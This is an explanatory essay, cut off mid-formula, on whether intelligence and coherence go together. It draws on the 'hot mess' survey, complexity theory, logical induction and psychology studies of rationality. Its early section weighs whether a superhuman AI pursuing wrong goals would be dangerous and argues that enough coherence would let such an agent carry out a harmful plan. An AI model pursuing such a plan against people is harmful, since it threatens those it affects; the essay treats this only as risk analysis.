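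Another reader suggested that people judge an agent against what it could have done. Someone who runs the heater with the window open on a cold day seems to be working against herself, because she could have closed the window, while a thermostat that heats the same room just seems limited. More intelligent agents have more options, so more of their mistakes look like self-sabotage rather than inability.

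The choice of entities may also have produced part of the trend. An organisation can become well known for its intelligence or for pursuing one aim with great persistence, while an organisation with neither quality tends to stay obscure. A list of famous organisations would then contain many that are strong in one quality and weak in the other, even if the two were unrelated among organisations in general. This objection is weaker for the organisms, since ants and oaks did not need either quality to get on the list.

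We can learn little from the survey about differences between people. The volunteer who listed the humans was uncomfortable naming anyone widely regarded as stupid, so the list included only people of average intelligence or above. A reader who examined the published rankings thought that the humans alone gave the theory little support. The same reader found that only two of the five raters had ranked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as more intelligent than an oak tree, so it is also unclear what some of the raters meant by "intelligence".

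### Relative and absolute coherence

Sohl-Dickstein argued that if more intelligent systems are less coherent, people should worry less about a superhuman machine that pursues the wrong goal. The writer Gwern objected that powerful agents routinely harm weaker but more coherent ones. A person who pours bleach down a drain kills amoebas without meaning to, however coherent the amoebas are. The survey's raters put the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, yet it passes laws that bind them. The survey would justify less worry only if someone also showed that incoherence grows fast enough to cancel the growth in power.

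*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* treats Gwern's comment as a sufficient refutation of the original post. The comment does refute the inference from incoherence to safety, but it leaves open whether intelligence and coherence go together, because Gwern's argument works even if every ranking in the survey was right.

Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated the point. He suggested that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. Suppose one system has a capability of 10 and applies 90% of it coherently, while another has a capability of 1,000 and applies 30%. Their effective capabilities are 9 and 300, so the less coherent system is much more effective. One of his critics proposed replacing intelligence with effective capability in the classic arguments about AI risk. The critic argued that developers select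 for effective capability because they want systems that get things done, so an intelligent but very incoherent system would lose out to its competitors.

A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* suggested separate names for two properties that this dispute tends to confuse. Relative coherence is how well an agent coordinates its parts compared with what small rearrangements of the same parts could achieve. Absolute coherence is the ability to coordinate many things at all. Google probably had more relative coherence when it had fewer than ten employees, since a team that small can easily work towards one purpose. Today it can coordinate far more work, but more of its projects overlap or get in each other's way.

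Learning can lower relative coherence in a single person too. The same commenter describes someone who studies a mathematics textbook superficially. She gets better at mathematics, because she can now solve the problems in the book. But she doesn't see how the new theorems relate to what she already knew, or recognise other situations in which they would help, so more of her knowledge is disconnected than before.

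This distinction makes the hot mess theory more plausible but less reassuring. Relative coherence may often fall as an agent gains abilities, because each new ability adds connections that the agent has yet to make. Absolute coherence should usually rise, because long and difficult tasks require an agent to coordinate many steps. An agent with enough absolute coherence could carry out a harmful plan no matter how wasteful the rest of its behaviour was.

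Another commenter noticed that the survey's question similarly combined different properties. It asked about a single utility function and a consistent set of goals, but also about the degree to which the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A person with many unrelated interests is hard to describe by one goal but need not undermine herself, while a person with only one aim undermines himself if he keeps making the same resolution and abandoning it.

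The victim of a money pump lacks relative coherence, since she ends up with less than she could have had from the same trades. Omohundro would expect an intelligent agent to remove such waste. But the agent has limited time and thought, and putting its preferences and beliefs in order leaves less of both for its other aims. It would do best to stop when further repairs would set those aims back more than they help. Where that point lies depends on how much time and thought consistency takes.

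### How hard it is to check for contradictions

Most philosophical accounts of rationality ignore the effort that consistency requires. Cherniak (1983) objected that philosophers almost universally idealise memory, citing W. V. Quine's influential model of human belief as an example. He instead proposed a theory of minimal rationality, in which a rational agent must draw some of the conclusions that follow from its beliefs and remove some of its inconsistencies, but need not do so in every case.

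A simple method of checking beliefs for contradictions shows why he lowered the standard. Suppose a host believes that if Ann comes to the party, Bob will come, and that if Bob comes, Carol will come. His third belief is that Ann will come and Carol won't. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but all three cannot. The host could check this mechanically with a truth table, which has one row for every combination of guests who might come. Three guests give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows, and none makes all three beliefs true. With *n* independent yes-or-no statements, the table has 2ⁿ rows, so each additional statement doubles the number of rows. Ten statements need 1,024 rows, and thirty need more than a billion.

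In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Cherniak imagined a computer that tests beliefs for consistency with a truth table, checking each row in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it ran for 20 billion years, which was then an estimate of the age of the universe, it could not finish the table for 138 independent beliefs, far fewer than a person has. Light crosses a proton in about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, so the computer could check about 2 × 10⁴¹ rows in 20 billion years, but the table has 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹.

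Truth tables are a crude method, and much faster ones exist for many sets of beliefs. But Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that the general problem of checking consistency is NP-complete. Anyone given a row that makes a set of statements all true can quickly confirm that the set is consistent. Finding such a row, or establishing that there isn't one, is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to confirm. Nobody has found a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though nobody has proved it. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that if beliefs can use "all" and "some" freely, no procedure can correctly settle every case, however long it runs.

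Probabilities are no easier to check for consistency. Suppose exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, will win an election, and a forecaster gives a 50% chance each to "A or B wins", "B or C wins" and "A or C wins". Any two of these figures are coherent, but all three together are not, because each candidate appears in two of the statements, so the probabilities must add up to 200%, and hers add up to 150%. George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that the general problem, called probabilistic satisfiability, is NP-complete. It remains NP-complete even if each statement only joins two simpler ones with "or", although checking such statements for plain logical contradictions is quick. Replacing firm beliefs with degrees of belief may therefore make consistency harder to check.

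These theorems concern the hardest cases, and practical cases are often much easier. Engineers check circuit designs with hundreds of thousands of yes-or-no variables using programs called SAT solvers, which exploit the designs' regular structure. Human beliefs also have structure. Someone's opinions about cheese have little bearing on her opinions about Portuguese grammar, so she can check each subject separately for consistency.

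Dividing beliefs in this way can keep a person from connecting related ones. In Cherniak's example, for at least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in cultures of bacteria and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. They did not put the two facts together and consider that moulds might release a substance that kills bacteria. These microbiologists failed to draw a conclusion, but someone who never considers two beliefs together can also fail to notice that they contradict each other.

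The mathematics therefore rules out perfect consistency for any agent with a large and varied set of beliefs, however intelligent. More intelligent agents can check more combinations of beliefs and may choose better which ones to check, but they also tend to have more beliefs. The theorems don't establish which effect is larger, so they don't show whether more intelligent agents are more or less consistent.

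### Logical induction as an attainable standard

If no agent can meet the ideal standard, a standard that a limited agent can meet would be useful. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, proposes one. The paper aims to describe good reasoning about statements that logic or mathematics settles but the reasoner has not yet worked out, such as whether the trillionth digit of π is a 7. The laws of probability require a probability of 1 for every mathematical truth that follows from one's assumptions, but a reasoner with limited time cannot know which statements those are.

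Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Each day the reasoner sets the prices, which serve as its probabilities. If it prices both a conjecture and its negation at 60 cents, a trader can sell it one share of each for $1.20 and owe only $1, a sure profit of 20 cents. If the reasoner repeats the mistake with new conjectures every day, the trader's profit grows without limit.

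The standard, called the logical induction criterion, is that no trader may exploit the market using a strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly. A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner that meets the criterion can still misprice statements, and some traders will make money from it, but it has to correct any pattern of mistakes that would let such a strategy exploit the market.

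If a reasoner meets the criterion, its probabilities settle over time and become fully coherent in the limit. It also learns patterns before it can prove the individual cases. If a quick program can list a series of provable statements, the reasoner comes to give each one a high probability by the time it appears on the list, even if proving it would take far longer. For distant digits of π that no quick method can predict, it comes to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

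Garrabrant and colleagues also constructed an algorithm that meets the criterion, so it can be met in principle, but the algorithm is much too slow to use. The guarantee concerns the long run, so the probabilities may still contradict each other on any given day. The theorem also doesn't imply that a system trained for some other purpose, such as predicting text, will satisfy the criterion.

Logical induction nevertheless weakens the argument from computational limits. An agent that can't be perfectly consistent may still become steadily more consistent, and it has to remove the contradictions that a quick search could find. This fits the conclusion of the exploitation argument, that the pressure on an agent to be consistent is strongest where it would easily encounter the waste its inconsistency causes.

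### When an inconsistent set of beliefs is reasonable

So far, both sides have treated consistency as desirable, even if it sometimes takes too much effort. David Makinson challenged this in 1965 with the preface paradox. A historian writes a book containing 300 claims, each of which she has carefully checked and believes. She also knows that nearly every book of this length, including her earlier ones, contains mistakes, so she writes in the preface that some errors surely remain. If all 300 claims are true, the preface is false. Her 301 beliefs therefore cannot all be true, which makes her logically inconsistent.

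It is hard to see what the historian should change. If she withdraws the remark in the preface, she claims to have written a book without errors, which contradicts all her experience. If she gives up enough of the book's claims to make the remark unnecessary, she discards many truths to avoid a few mistakes. A more intelligent historian would face the same problem, and might be more aware of her own fallibility.

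The paradox is much less puzzling if belief comes in degrees. Suppose she is 99% confident in each claim and treats the possible errors as independent. The probability that all 300 claims are true is then 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so she should be about 95% confident that the book contains a mistake. These probabilities are coherent, so no bookmaker could construct a Dutch book against them. The paradox therefore counts against requiring all of a person's outright beliefs to be logically consistent, but it gives no reason to abandon probabilistic coherence.

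A defender of logical consistency can answer that the historian doesn't believe any of the claims outright and only considers each one very probable. This restores consistency, but the same reasoning applies to almost everything people believe about the world, so they would have hardly any outright beliefs left.

An inconsistent historian can rely on short arguments from her book while distrusting any that need all of it. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so she could prove whatever she liked, but the philosopher Ernest Adams showed why this usually doesn't get her into trouble. In a valid argument, the chance that the conclusion is false is never greater than the sum of the chances that each premise is false. If she combines five of her claims, each with a 1% chance of error, the chance that her conclusion is wrong is at most 5%. If she combines all 300, the limit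 is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

Variation between attempts can also be reasonable. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock is easy to beat. The best defence against a skilled opponent is to choose among the three options at random, with equal probability. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* makes this point about games in general, and adds that a language model that always gave the same answer would be useless to him for creative writing.

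### Shortcuts as the best use of limited thought

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who study human cognition with computer models, explain some ordinary mistakes by the time and effort that thinking takes. In *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), they propose judging a way of thinking by weighing the quality of the decisions it produces against the time and effort it takes. The best strategy by this measure often falls short of ideal reasoning. For example, people asked to estimate an unfamiliar number often start from one they know and adjust it step by step. If each step takes effort and improves the estimate less than the one before, it makes sense to stop early. The final estimate then stays too close to the starting point, and a different starting point would have led to a different answer.

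A sensible shortcut can produce inconsistency. Suppose a commuter can bet a dollar, at even odds, on whether the bus or the tram will arrive first. The bus comes first on 70% of days, but she has never counted. She recalls past days at random, one per minute, and bets on whichever came first more often on those days. If she recalls one day, she bets on the bus with probability 0.7 and wins with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, for an average profit of 16 cents. If she recalls three days, she wins about 61% of the time, for an average profit of about 23 cents.

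Thinking longer improves each bet, but if she can place as many bets as she likes, she earns more by recalling a single day each time. In three minutes she can make three quick bets with a total expected profit of 48 cents, or one careful bet with an expected profit of 23 cents. If she bets quickly, she will give different answers to the same question on 42% of pairs of occasions, and she would score poorly on a test of consistency. *One and Done?* (2014), by Edward Vul and colleagues, similarly shows that making decisions from very few samples is often the best use of a person's time.

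The weakness of this approach is its flexibility. A researcher who is free to choose how heavily to weigh the time and effort of thinking can make almost any mistake look optimal. Lieder and Griffiths ask researchers to derive predictions from these assumptions, test them against people's behaviour and revise the assumptions where the predictions fail. Such an explanation deserves belief only when it predicts more than the mistake it was meant to explain. Psychologists have also documented errors whose consequences were far worse than the effort of thinking a little longer.

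Resource rationality also gives less support to a lasting separation between intelligence and consistency than it first seems to. If the commuter could recall a thousand days in a second, she would discover that the bus usually comes first and would bet on it every time. An agent that needs less time and effort to think should therefore be more consistent on any fixed problem whose answer matters to it. The effect may disappear when the agent moves on to harder problems. A machine that thinks a million times faster than the commuter but has to plan deliveries for a whole continent may still find it best to accept a rough answer that would differ on a second attempt.

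## How closely intelligence and logical reasoning go together in people

In studies since the 1990s, Stanovich and West found a moderate link between intelligence and performance on some reasoning problems, and almost none on others. The strength of the link depends largely on whether people can easily see that a problem tests consistency.

### Three kinds of reasoning problem

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, such as "All mammals walk, whales are mammals, therefore whales walk." This argument is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, even though the conclusion is false. Anyone who accepts both premises and denies the conclusion is logically inconsistent. The argument "All living things need water, roses need water, therefore roses are living things" has a true conclusion but is invalid, because both premises could be true even if roses were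 not alive. Many people accept the argument about roses and reject the one about whales. Psychologists call this tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable "belief bias".

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a problem with four cards in the 1960s. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, D, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true. The correct answer is the A and the 7, because the rule is false if the A has no 3 on its back or the 7 has an A on its back. Nearly everyone picks the A, but many people also pick the 3, which can't break the rule because other letters are allowed to go with a 3.

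In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021), 331 people tried ten problems of this type and solved fewer than one on average. Only 6% of answers to the abstract versions, such as the one about letters and numbers, were right. People do better when the rule concerns something familiar, such as the legal drinking age, and better still when they imagine being a police officer enforcing it.

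The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) consists of three short questions, each of which suggests an intuitive wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people think of 10 cents. At that price, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. When Stanovich, West and their colleague Maggie Toplak gave the test to 346 people, mostly undergraduates, 56% got every question wrong and 7% got all three right.

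### How the link varies from task to task

In 1998 Stanovich and West published experiments with 954 participants. They measured intelligence with the SAT, an American university admission test whose scores correlate strongly with *g*. The table shows how students' SAT scores correlated with their performance on eight tasks. One experiment had about 180 students and another about 530, and three of the tasks appeared in both.

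| Task | What a good reasoner does | Correlation with SAT score |
|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | Judges whether the conclusion follows, even if it is unbelievable | 0.47 and 0.41 |
| Wason's cards | Picks the cards that could break the rule | 0.39 |
| Statistical reasoning | Trusts a large survey of car buyers over one friend's story | 0.35 and 0.38 |
| Evaluating arguments | Judges an argument separately from her own opinion | 0.36 and 0.37 |
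| Detecting a relationship | Reads correctly from a table of results whether two things go together | 0.24 |
| Testing a hypothesis | Changes one factor at a time | 0.22 |
| "If only" thinking | Does not blame a decision more because a better outcome is easy to imagine | 0.21 |
| Outcome bias | Judges a decision by what the person knew, not by how it turned out | 0.17 |

Stanovich and West combined the seven tasks from the larger experiment into one score, which had a correlation of 0.55 with the SAT, higher than for any single task. Combining scores raises the correlation because luck and carelessness partly cancel out. Intelligence hardly correlated with two other biases, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's opinions and overconfidence in one's answers to factual questions.

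Performance on several of the tasks correlated at between 0.25 and 0.40, so some people are reliably worse at reasoning than others. These results count against a common defence of human rationality, that people know how to reason correctly and only slip up now and then. If every mistake were a momentary lapse, someone who failed on the syllogisms would be no more likely than anyone else to fail on the cards. Limited mental capacity can't be the whole explanation either, because on every task some students with below-average SAT scores for their university found the right answer.

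### Biases that intelligence does not reduce

Ten years later, Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported seven studies in which many of the best-known biases had no correlation with ability. These included:

- framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options come in different words;
- anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it;
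- the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue with something because they have already paid for it;
- the conjunction effect, in which people judge a combination of two things to be more likely than one of them alone.

A further experiment found that more able people avoided belief bias more often. They also did better on Wason's cards and were less prone to probability matching. Suppose a die has four green sides and two red ones, and a player wins a dollar for each correct guess. Her best strategy is to guess green every time, which wins about 67% of the rolls. Many people instead match the probabilities, guessing green two thirds of the time and red one third, and win only about 56%.

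Much of this difference comes from how the experimenters presented the problems. Suppose a public health plan will save 200 of 600 people, so that 400 will die. In a within-subjects design, each participant reads both descriptions of the plan at some point and can notice that they are equivalent. In a between-subjects design, one group reads that 200 people will be saved and another reads that 400 will die. No participant can contradict herself, because each answers only one version. The experimenters can only compare the groups and check whether the gap between them is smaller among people with high test scores. Stanovich and West used between-subjects designs for many of the biases in their 2008 studies.

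The link between intelligence and the conjunction effect depends on the study's design. In a well-known problem, participants read a description of Linda that fits the stereotype of a feminist activist. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Burgoyne and colleagues put the two statements side by side and asked which was more likely. Performance on such problems correlated at 0.39 with scores on Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a grid of visual patterns. When each participant judges only one of the statements, and so cannot compare them, more intelligent people no longer do better.

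Daniel Kahneman remarked that much of life resembles a between-subjects experiment, in which each person sees only one version of a problem. A patient, for example, usually hears either the survival rate of an operation or its death rate, and has to think of the other herself. Intelligence seems to help people far more with resolving an inconsistency they have been shown than with finding one on their own. This is a problem for the argument that an intelligent agent would repair its inconsistencies to avoid losses, since it can only repair the ones it finds.

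The 2008 list also includes preferences for certainty that violate expected utility theory, like those in the Allais paradox. This may be because intelligence doesn't help people follow the independence axiom, or because rationality doesn't require the axiom. Paul Slovic and Tversky suggested in 1974 that if people accept a principle more readily the better they understand it, that is evidence for the principle. They gave people an argument for the independence axiom and Allais's argument against it. Participants found Allais's argument at least as convincing, and they did not tend to change their choices to fit the axiom.

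The rule against framing effects does well by the same test, because people choose more consistently across different wordings when they have to take more time or give reasons. So do the rules of logic, since more able people follow them more often on syllogisms and Wason's card task. The opinions of people with high SAT scores are a fallible guide to what rationality requires, as are majority and expert opinion. But the pattern fits the philosophical debate, in which the independence axiom is also harder to defend than the rule against cyclical preferences.

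### Myside bias

Myside bias is the tendency to weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. Its relation to intelligence is very different from that of belief bias, although the two sound almost the same. Stanovich, West and Toplak reviewed the research on myside bias in 2013 and found that its size had very little to do with intelligence. In several experiments the correlation was zero.

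In one of the researchers' own experiments, participants read that a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in another car in a crash. 78% of these mostly American participants said the United States should ban it. Another group read that the Ford Explorer was equally dangerous and that Germany was considering a ban, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Both groups were given the Ford Explorer's real figures. Participants above the median in intelligence favoured the American car as much as those below it.

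Stanovich and West found the same in a survey of students' opinions. Smokers, for example, were less likely than others to acknowledge the harm of second-hand smoke, and heavier drinkers were less likely to acknowledge the risks of alcohol. They identified 15 such biases, and none was smaller among the more able students. Earlier work by the psychologist David Perkins suggests why. He asked people to list arguments about a controversial issue. The more intelligent ones listed more arguments in total, but intelligence had much less to do with how many they listed for the other side. They used their extra ability mostly to support the view they already held.

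Stanovich, West and Toplak use the experiments' instructions to explain why intelligence helps people avoid belief bias more than myside bias. In experiments with syllogisms, participants are told to assume that the premises are true, however odd they seem, and to judge only whether the conclusion follows. This takes mental effort, and intelligent people have more capacity for it. The instructions in the myside experiments only ask participants to give arguments on both sides, or to grade somebody else's reasoning about abortion, without telling them to set their own opinions aside. Intelligent people could probably do so if they tried, but it doesn't occur to them.

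Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia", by analogy with dyslexia, for a failure to think and act rationally despite adequate intelligence. If intelligence barely protects people against myside bias or framing effects, then people who are intelligent but irrational in these ways must be very common, even though the word can suggest a rare disorder.

### Whether rationality is a separate ability

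Correlations between single tests understate the link between the underlying abilities, because every score also reflects luck, mood and the choice of questions. Burgoyne and colleagues therefore estimated latent variables, which capture what several tests have in common and leave out most of what is specific to each. They estimated their 331 participants' general intelligence from ten tests of reasoning, memory and attention, and their rationality from three more: Wason's cards, the conjunction problems, and a test in which a stereotype conflicts with statistics.

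The two latent variables correlated at 0.54. This is higher than the 0.39 between the conjunction problems and Raven's matrices, but a standard correction for unreliable tests accounts for most of the gap. The correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, which measure how free each test is from random error on a scale from 0 to 1. Burgoyne and colleagues put these at 0.69 and 0.81, so the corrected figure is

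0.39 / √(0.69 × 0.81) ≈ 0.52.

A correlation of 0.54 means that intelligence and rationality share about 29% of their variance. It may be easier to picture in terms of pairs of people. If both traits follow a normal distribution, the chance that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people is also the more rational is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. For r = 0.54 this gives about 68%. With no correlation it would be 50%, and with a perfect one 100%. So intelligence is a useful guide to who reasons better, but it would pick the wrong person in almost a third of pairs. With a correlation of 0.17, like the one for outcome bias, it would be wrong about 45% of the time.

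Other studies that combine many problems have found similar or stronger links. Burgoyne and colleagues report that a test of decision-making skill correlated at 0.61 with Raven's matrices. A battery of 20 rationality tests by Stanovich, West and Toplak correlated at 0.695 with a short test of vocabulary and analogies.

Burgoyne and colleagues then asked whether the three rationality tests had anything in common besides general intelligence. They did, and this shared part was nearly as strong as before they accounted for intelligence. But it is unclear whether it should be called "rationality", because it mostly reflected the two tests about probability and only weakly the one about cards. People who have learned some probability theory would do well on both probability tests. Both also ask participants to choose the more likely of two statements.

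On a fourth test, participants who did better on everything else gave answers further from the correct ones. One question asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive for skin cancer has the disease, if 1% of people have it and the test detects 99.5% of cases and gives a false alarm for 0.5% of healthy people. Of 20,000 people, 200 have the disease and 199 of them test positive. Of the 19,800 healthy people, 99 also test positive. The answer is 199 out of 298, or about 67%, although many people say 99.5%. Burgoyne and colleagues left the fourth test out of their estimate of rationality. They suspect that the questions were confusing, partly because some of them omitted the rate of false alarms, but they acknowledge that the result could also be evidence against the existence of a single ability to be rational.

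Even the stereotype test is open to dispute. One question describes Kurt, who works long hours on Wall Street and wears Armani suits, and asks whether he lives in a condo or a farmhouse. In his group, people in farmhouses outnumber people in condos by roughly 332 to 1, so the official answer is the farmhouse. But if the description is 300 times as likely to fit someone in a condo as someone in a farmhouse, it almost cancels out those odds, and a participant who reasoned carefully might still choose the condo and be marked wrong.

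Timothy Bates, a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh, concluded by contrast that rationality is not a separate ability from intelligence. According to Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, Bates analysed data from 1,570 Australian twins who took the CRT and tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning and pattern finding. A single factor accounted for performance on all the tests, and adding a separate factor for rationality did not improve the fit. Bates called the CRT "a great little IQ test". Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so he also estimated genetic influence by comparing how similar the two kinds of twins were. He found that genes strongly influenced both intelligence and CRT scores, and that much of the overlap between them was genetic.

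The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured rationality differently. Bates used the CRT, a short test of arithmetic with misleading questions, and compared it with a set of tests that included numerical reasoning. The CRT contains nothing about the Linda problem, myside bias or sunk costs. Because it was his only test of rationality, Bates also could not find what different tests of rationality have in common, which Burgoyne and colleagues were looking for. He has good evidence that the CRT mostly measures intelligence, but he would need a wider range of problems to show that rationality in general is nothing more than intelligence.

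Stanovich, West and Toplak have evidence that the CRT also measures something besides intelligence. In their study of 346 people, it explained a further 11% of the variance in performance on syllogisms and 15 other reasoning problems after they accounted for intelligence, attention, memory and attitudes to thinking. They suggest that it captures a tendency to accept the first answer that comes to mind, which ordinary intelligence tests miss because their questions rarely suggest a tempting wrong answer. But their intelligence test had only two parts, so it measured intelligence imperfectly. If the CRT is a good short IQ test, as Bates believes, it would improve their predictions simply by making up for some of that imperfection.

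### How intelligence might help

Intelligent people may reason better because they are better at controlling their attention. In one of the attention tests that Burgoyne and colleagues used, an asterisk flashes on one side of a screen and a letter appears briefly on the other. A participant who glances at the asterisk, as people automatically do, misses the letter. Resisting the glance is similar to resisting the thought that the ball costs 10 cents. When Burgoyne and colleagues accounted for attention control, the correlation between rationality and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems fell from 0.56 to 0.32. The correlation between rationality and short-term memory under distraction fell from 0.44 to 0.10, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

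This explanation assumes that intuition suggests the wrong answer and that careful thought corrects it. Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues questioned this assumption in *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?*, with two experiments on 112 and 224 people. Before each problem, they told participants whether to answer by logic or by what they believed about the world. In some problems the two conflicted, as in the argument "All cars are blurbs and all blurbs are cheap, so all cars are cheap." The right answer is "valid" if participants are told to use logic and "unbelievable" if they are told to use belief.

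The less able participants found it harder to ignore their beliefs than to ignore the logic, as we would expect if belief always came first and logic took effort. The more able participants found the logic harder to ignore, and it interfered when they judged whether a conclusion was believable. In the second experiment, which used statistics and stereotypes instead of syllogisms, the pattern held even when participants had to answer quickly. So intelligent people may have an advantage partly because the right answer comes to mind without much effort. Burgoyne and colleagues mention practice as one possible reason, since a method of reasoning can become automatic with use.

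Willingness to think also plays a part, although the measured effect is small. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a study in which attitudes such as open-mindedness explained a further 3% of the variance in rationality after accounting for SAT scores. These attitudes are measured with questionnaires, and people may not describe their own thinking accurately.

### Consistency in economic choices

Most of the problems so far have a correct answer known in advance, but economists can test consistency without deciding what anyone ought to want. For *Rationality and Cooperation* (2026), Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos tested 256 people in Nottingham using a method that Syngjoo Choi and colleagues developed in 2007 and 2014. In each of 25 rounds, a participant spends a budget on points in two accounts, A and B. The computer then picks one account at random, with equal probability, and pays out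 the points in it. The price of points in each account changes from round to round.

Suppose that in one round the whole budget would buy 100 points in A or 200 in B, and the participant chooses 80 in A and 40 in B. In another round the whole budget would buy 200 points in A or 100 in B, and she chooses 40 in A and 80 in B. In each round, she could have bought the other round's combination for only 80% of her budget, so her choices imply that she prefers each combination to the other. No single utility function that values more points over fewer can explain both choices, so she violates GARP.

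A consistency score between 0 and 1 measures how serious such violations are. It is the largest fraction by which every budget can be multiplied so that no contradiction remains. In this example the score is 0.8, which economists often interpret to mean that she wasted 20% of her money.

A participant who always put everything into account A would get a perfect GARP score, even in rounds when A was much more expensive. Her choices would be consistent but wasteful, because the two accounts are equally likely to pay out and B would have given her more points in those rounds. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues therefore used a stricter version of the test that also penalises choices plainly worse than another the participant could afford.

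They also gave everyone a 12-question version of Raven's matrices, and found that intelligence and consistency were "correlated but only mildly". Short intelligence tests are less reliable, which may have weakened the correlation. But the two also seem to affect behaviour differently. Participants later played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each can get a slightly larger reward by betraying the other. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues had divided them into four groups by consistency and matched them only with others in their group. By the later games, the most consistent group was cooperating almost 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for the others.

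Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues attribute the difference to two kinds of error. A player who intends to copy her partner's last move might know that she should cooperate but betray him anyway, or she might lose track of which move her strategy requires. They found that more consistent people made fewer errors of the first kind, while intelligence mainly reduced the second. On this account, consistent choice depends partly on discipline in carrying out decisions, which intelligence tests don't measure.

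In a 2022 experiment by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, participants often broke rules of rational choice that they had said they wanted to follow. When they saw the conflict, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in only 13%. This is some evidence that agents repair inconsistencies they become aware of, although in many cases the participants did not.

### Overlapping tests and narrow samples

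Scores on intelligence and reasoning tests correlate partly because intelligence tests contain reasoning problems. In one intelligence test that Burgoyne and colleagues used, people look at groups of letters such as NLIK, PLIK, QLIK, THIK and VLIK, and find the one that breaks the pattern (THIK, which has no L). This is similar to finding the card that could break a rule. If an intelligence test consisted entirely of syllogisms, its correlation with a test of syllogisms would not show whether intelligence makes people logical.

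But shared content can't explain the whole link. The battery of 20 rationality tests correlated at 0.695 with a test that consisted mostly of vocabulary, and knowing what a word means involves no logical deduction. Rationality also correlated at 0.49 with attention control, measured by tasks such as naming the colour of a printed word or the direction of an arrow. Vocabulary depends heavily on education, so schooling could explain the correlation with the vocabulary test.

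Most of these studies also recruited university students, who vary less in intelligence than the whole population because universities select them partly by ability. A narrow range makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Height matters a great deal in basketball, for example, but among professional players, who are nearly all tall, it says less about who is best. Suppose intelligence and reasoning correlate at 0.50 in the whole population, where IQ scores have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 15 points, and that among students the standard deviation is only 10. If the relationship is otherwise the same for both groups, the correlation among students would be

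r = (0.50 × 10/15) / √(1 − 0.50² + 0.50² × (10/15)²) ≈ 0.36.

The figures in the table above are therefore probably too low for people in general. Burgoyne and colleagues avoided much of this problem by recruiting from the city of Atlanta as well as from a university, so about half of their participants had never been to college.

A narrow range of intelligence in a sample shrinks a correlation without removing it. If myside bias were as closely linked to intelligence as performance on syllogisms is, the students in the myside bias experiments should still have shown a clear correlation. Stanovich, West and Toplak accept that their samples were narrow but point out that correlations of zero are surprising even among students.

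## Whether schooling explains the link in people

People who spend longer in education tend to score higher on intelligence tests, and schools also teach skills that people need to solve reasoning problems. Schooling could explain some of the correlation of 0.54 that Burgoyne and colleagues found between intelligence and rationality. If schooling explained most of that correlation, intelligence alone might do little to make an agent consistent.

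### Three causal explanations

Schooling could be a confound, it could be a route by which intelligence improves reasoning, or both traits could come from one underlying ability. In these diagrams, an arrow means "raises":

- Confound: intelligence ← schooling → logical reasoning
- Route: intelligence → schooling → logical reasoning
- Shared ability: intelligence ← underlying ability → logical reasoning

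Schooling could be a confound that raises both intelligence test scores and logical reasoning. When a village gets its first school, for example, the children learn words and patterns that raise their scores, and they also learn to argue from stated assumptions. Intelligence could also improve reasoning by leading to more schooling, as when a child who finds lessons easy stays until 18 and learns to reason logically in the extra years. A third explanation is a shared ability, which might be the capacity to keep several things in mind at once. This would help with both pattern puzzles and syllogisms whether or not someone goes to school. The twin study by Bates fits this third explanation because it found that much of the overlap was genetic, although genes could also act by keeping people in education. All three explanations could be partly true.

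A partial correlation estimates how strong a link would be among people with the same amount of schooling. If I stands for intelligence, L for logical reasoning and S for schooling, the formula is

r(IL·S) = (r(IL) − r(IS) × r(LS)) / √((1 − r(IS)²)(1 − r(LS)²)).

As an invented example, take the observed correlation of 0.54 and suppose that schooling correlates at 0.5 with intelligence and 0.4 with logical reasoning. Then

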